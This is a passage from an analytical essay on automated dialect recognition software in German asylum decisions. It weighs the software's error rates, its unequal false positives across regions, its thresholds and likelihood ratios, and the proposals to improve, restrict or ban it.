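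The way to fix this error is to accept several labels for one place, such as both "Iraqi" and "Levantine" for someone who says he grew up near Deir ez-Zor. The argument for this comes from dialect research, not from a trial in an asylum office. Accepting both labels also makes the test easier to cheat, because an Iraqi posing as a Syrian then only has to name a village in that area. If 100 Iraqis did this and the software correctly labelled 85 of them "Iraqi", all 85 would pass.

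The test is nearly worthless for such a claim, since the impostor and the truthful villager get the same result. Hoskin and colleagues suggest considering the most likely false explanation before ordering an analysis, and ordering one only if it could tell a true claim from a false one. An office that followed this advice would need a list of border regions where dialect does not help. It would then skip the test for the man from the Iraqi border and ask him about his village instead.

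Software can also return a result meaning that none of its labels fits, as DIAS does with "other dialect" and "other language". How an official should interpret that result depends on where the applicant claims to be from. DIAS has no Yemeni model, so "other dialect" is roughly the expected result for a Yemeni and should not count against him. The same result is more surprising for a man who says he is from Damascus, because BAMF trained the software on thousands of Levantine recordings. Interpreting results this way might have helped many of the Yemenis whose claims DIAS did not support in early 2022. It would not help a Yemeni whom the software confidently labels Egyptian.

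### Expectations that fit the person

No list of labels covers someone like the young Kurd who left Syria at eight and whose speech mixed features from two countries. An official could instead work out from his life history how he should sound, as Matras does. The evidence that this can work comes from appeals in which it helped correct a refusal, and those appeals don't show how often it would also excuse an impostor.

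Hoskin and colleagues doubt that anyone can test an expectation about how a person should speak. People often adapt their speech to those around them only temporarily, and how much of the change lasts varies from person to person. To judge whether two years in Egypt explain an Egyptian pronunciation, a linguist would need recordings of many people with similar histories, including some from before they moved. Such a collection is unlikely to exist. Hoskin and colleagues also distrust details that applicants add after a negative report, such as a stay in a refugee camp or regularly watching certain television channels.

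BAMF could avoid disputes over details added later by recording a short life history at registration, before the applicant describes the picture. Even then, an analyst could often say only that the speech fits the applicant's story but could also come from an impostor.

### Comparing two explanations

A likelihood ratio would stop officials from reading "70% Iraqi" as a 70% chance that the man is Iraqi. It would also make them compare two explanations. The Association of Forensic Science Providers, which represents forensic scientists in Britain and Ireland, sets this comparison as a general rule for experts. An expert who cannot find a reasonable alternative explanation must say that they cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

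Hoskin and colleagues give the example of Sally Clark, whom an English court convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. An expert had told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. The jury also needed to know the chance that a mother would kill two babies, which is very small too. An appeal court quashed the convictions in 2003. An official who thinks "few Syrians talk like this" makes a similar mistake if he doesn't ask how many false claimants do.

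The ratio depends on how many local people speak each dialect and where false claimants come from, and BAMF has published neither figure. In the earlier example, varying these figures produced ratios from 0.36 to 1.9 for the same recording. Reporting a range of about 0.4 to 2 would show the official that the recording is inconclusive, while reporting only 0.36 would make a guess look like a measurement.

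### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Suppose an agency tests 1,000 people who say they are from Damascus and 1,000 who say they are from eastern Syria, and that 800 people in each group are telling the truth.

| | Damascus | Eastern Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful people flagged | 20 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| False claims missed | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 10% |

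The test makes 100 mistakes in each group, so it is equally accurate for both. But it flags truthful people from eastern Syria four times as often as truthful people from Damascus. Most of its mistakes in the Damascus group let impostors through, perhaps Jordanians whose speech the software also labels Levantine.

Publishing the false positive rate for each group would expose this difference. Fursule and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately for men and women, along with the make-up of the training data. For dialect tests, the groups would need to be narrower than nationalities, because a single figure for Syrians would hide the difference in the table. But error rates measured on small groups are uncertain. If a test flags 5 of 100 people known to be truthful, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

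An agency that knows the rates differ might try to make them equal. Fursule and colleagues did this by setting a separate threshold for each sex. When they trained detectors on all the women's recordings and a quarter of the men's, a shared threshold flagged 1.2% of real women and 3.7% of real men. Separate thresholds brought the men's rate down to 1.2%, but the detectors then caught only 85% of fake male voices, down from 97%. When they trained on all the men's recordings and a quarter of the women's, separate thresholds made the rates equal by raising the men's from 0.9% to 4.2%, without lowering the women's.

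Separate thresholds would be harder to use in asylum cases, because the person's group is in dispute. If an office treated people from eastern Syria more leniently, impostors would have a reason to say they came from there.

### What a higher threshold costs

An agency can also flag only the clearest mismatches. In another invented example, 900 of 1,000 applicants are telling the truth, and the agency flags anyone whose claimed dialect scores below a set percentage.

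| Flag if the claimed dialect scores | Truthful people flagged | False claims caught | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 135 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 61% |
| Below 20% | 45 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 43% |
| Below 5% | 9 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 23% |

The second rule wrongly flags 90 fewer truthful people than the first but misses 25 more false claims. The third wrongly flags 36 fewer than the second but misses 30 more, which is a much less favourable trade-off. An office that considers a wrong flag at least as bad as a missed false claim should still choose the third rule.

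The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. If a flag leads to a few neutral questions, the first rule would delay 135 truthful people by some minutes, and the office might reasonably accept that. If a flag can defeat a claim, the office needs a much stricter rule. But every rule in the table would still flag an eastern Syrian whose speech scores 2% Levantine, because the software labels him with high confidence.

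### A flag that only prompts a question

The German government says BAMF already uses DIAS this way. But the members of parliament whose questions it answered in November 2026 wrote that experience and expert opinion suggest the result often strongly influences decisions.

The office could enforce the rule by changing what the interviewer sees. The file could list the applicant's childhood, family languages and travels as topics to cover, without giving the percentages or mentioning Iraq. Officials would then have to justify the written decision without the dialect result, and a court could check whether they had. This would prevent officials from relying too much on the software, but a tired or hostile interviewer could still misjudge the answers.

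The rule also discards information. Under the first threshold in the table, 98% of the people whose speech matches their claim are truthful, compared with 61% of those flagged and 90% of all applicants. A mismatch has to make a claim less believable if a match makes it more so. An office that counted only the matches would be more lenient than the evidence alone justifies.

That leniency is defensible while nobody knows the real false positive rate, because 61% could just as well be 88% or 18%. Better evidence can also replace much of the lost information. If a man can describe his school and neighbours near Deir ez-Zor, and other sources confirm the details, his answers are better evidence of his origin than his vowels.

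### Proving identity without the voice

A simpler option for banks is to let customers prove who they are in another way, such as with a code in the bank's app or an identity document, which most customers can do. The voice check would be no more accurate, but its mistakes would do customers less harm.

The fake-voice detector in the earlier example flagged 2% of real callers overall and 10% of those with a particular accent. If 95% of flagged callers, with or without the accent, can prove their identity another way, the bank turns away 0.1% of real callers overall and 0.5% of those with the accent. Callers with the accent are still turned away at five times the overall rate, but the difference has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 0.4.

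The alternative has to be practical, unlike the trip to a distant branch that BMO asked of Enok Ripley. It should be open to everyone, not only to customers who explain their situation to the bank. But it can also let in thieves, such as someone who has stolen both the customer's details and their phone. Customers without a smartphone or a nearby branch may have no usable alternative.

### Improve it, restrict it or ban it?

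Officials who want better tools argue that they have to decide claims from people without documents, with or without software. Without it, they would rely more on their own impressions, which nobody records or measures. Software applies the same models in every office, costs less than a linguist and can improve with training. AlgorithmWatch reported that Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Greece, Switzerland and Lithuania were taking part in a pilot project on a common European language test based on DIAS.

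A consistent program that misjudges one eastern Syrian will probably misjudge the next one too. BAMF seems able to manage without the software, since it dropped the test for Pashto speakers and most of its offices almost stopped using the software in 2024. Officials could best answer the critics by publishing false positive rates, which would show whether training has made the software fairer.

Welfens and colleagues make a related criticism of Germany's bill on AI in migration administration, objecting that the government presents AI as the only solution to slow procedures and neglects alternatives such as more staff or simpler rules. According to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026), expert opinions on the bill at November's hearing ranged from clear approval to complete rejection.

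Many linguists accept origin analysis if qualified people do it. A linguist can notice that an applicant is speaking formally, ask for another recording and explain the conclusion feature by feature, so another linguist can challenge it. Hoskin and colleagues want asylum courts to adopt a code of conduct for these experts, like those in criminal law. They also want to double the price of reports, which they estimate would cost Britain £1.2 million a year. They expect savings in return, because the state houses applicants while it decides their claims.

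The evidence for human analysts is also weak. Agencies and counter-experts often contradict each other, and a code of conduct would not remove one of the reasons. According to Verrips, whom Hoskin and colleagues quote, the Dutch immigration service reverses a refusal only if the second expert confirms the claimed origin with high certainty. An expert who finds the claim only plausible therefore cannot help the applicant, which puts experts under pressure to overstate their certainty. To remove that pressure, agencies would have to accept uncertain reports as a reason to look at a case again.

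Linguists cannot test every asylum seeker, as Germany found in 2015 and 2016. But they do not need to if agencies reserve analysis for cases where the applicant's origin is in dispute and their dialect could settle it.

European Digital Rights, a privacy advocacy group, wants to ban automated dialect recognition in asylum procedures. AlgorithmWatch reports that the group compares it to AI that claims to predict sexual orientation or political beliefs. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the group joined Access Now and more than 160 other organisations in demanding a ban on several uses of AI in migration, including biometric categorisation (sorting people by physical or behavioural traits), but the Act as adopted bans much less. The version of their statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says that some risks "will never be fixed by technical means or procedural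 safeguards". Privacy International's *Joint statement* adds that such systems reinforce "racialised suspicion" of people on the move.

The comparison with predicting sexual orientation is the weakest part of their case, because people do learn to speak from those around them, and this often leaves traces in their speech. Their argument about safeguards is harder to answer. Several of the repairs need information that BAMF does not have or will not publish, and some errors would remain even with perfect recordings. Applicants cannot easily refuse the test, since BAMF justifies it partly by their legal duty to cooperate. A mistake that leads to deportation may be impossible to undo.

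Defenders of the software can point out that a ban would also deprive truthful applicants without papers of a result that supports them. An office could make up for this loss by letting applicants request a linguist's report, as Sweden does. Officials could still judge accents by ear, so a ban would need to come with better training. Clara Bünger, the Left member of parliament who has questioned the government about DIAS, called for such training instead of "fallible and expensive technical solutions".

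A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously backed a draft resolution for a narrower ban (Council of Europe, 2025). It would prohibit automated credibility assessments and require independent evaluation and human review of AI in asylum procedures. Whether the ban covered DIAS would depend on its wording. BAMF could say that DIAS assesses dialect, not credibility, but Verfassungsblog describes the result as a first indication of whether an applicant's statements about origin are credible.

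Authorities could also stop using a system until its operator shows that it works. The Workers' Welfare Association, a German charity, wants an independent commission to examine AI in administrative procedures before authorities build any new system. The equivalent for DIAS would be to suspend it until BAMF publishes the 2024 evaluation and the false positive rates. The Netherlands set a precedent when it halted GeoMatch, an algorithm for deciding where to settle refugees, during its pilot phase. At the current rate of about 300 tests a month, suspension would disrupt BAMF's work little, and it would give the agency a reason to publish.
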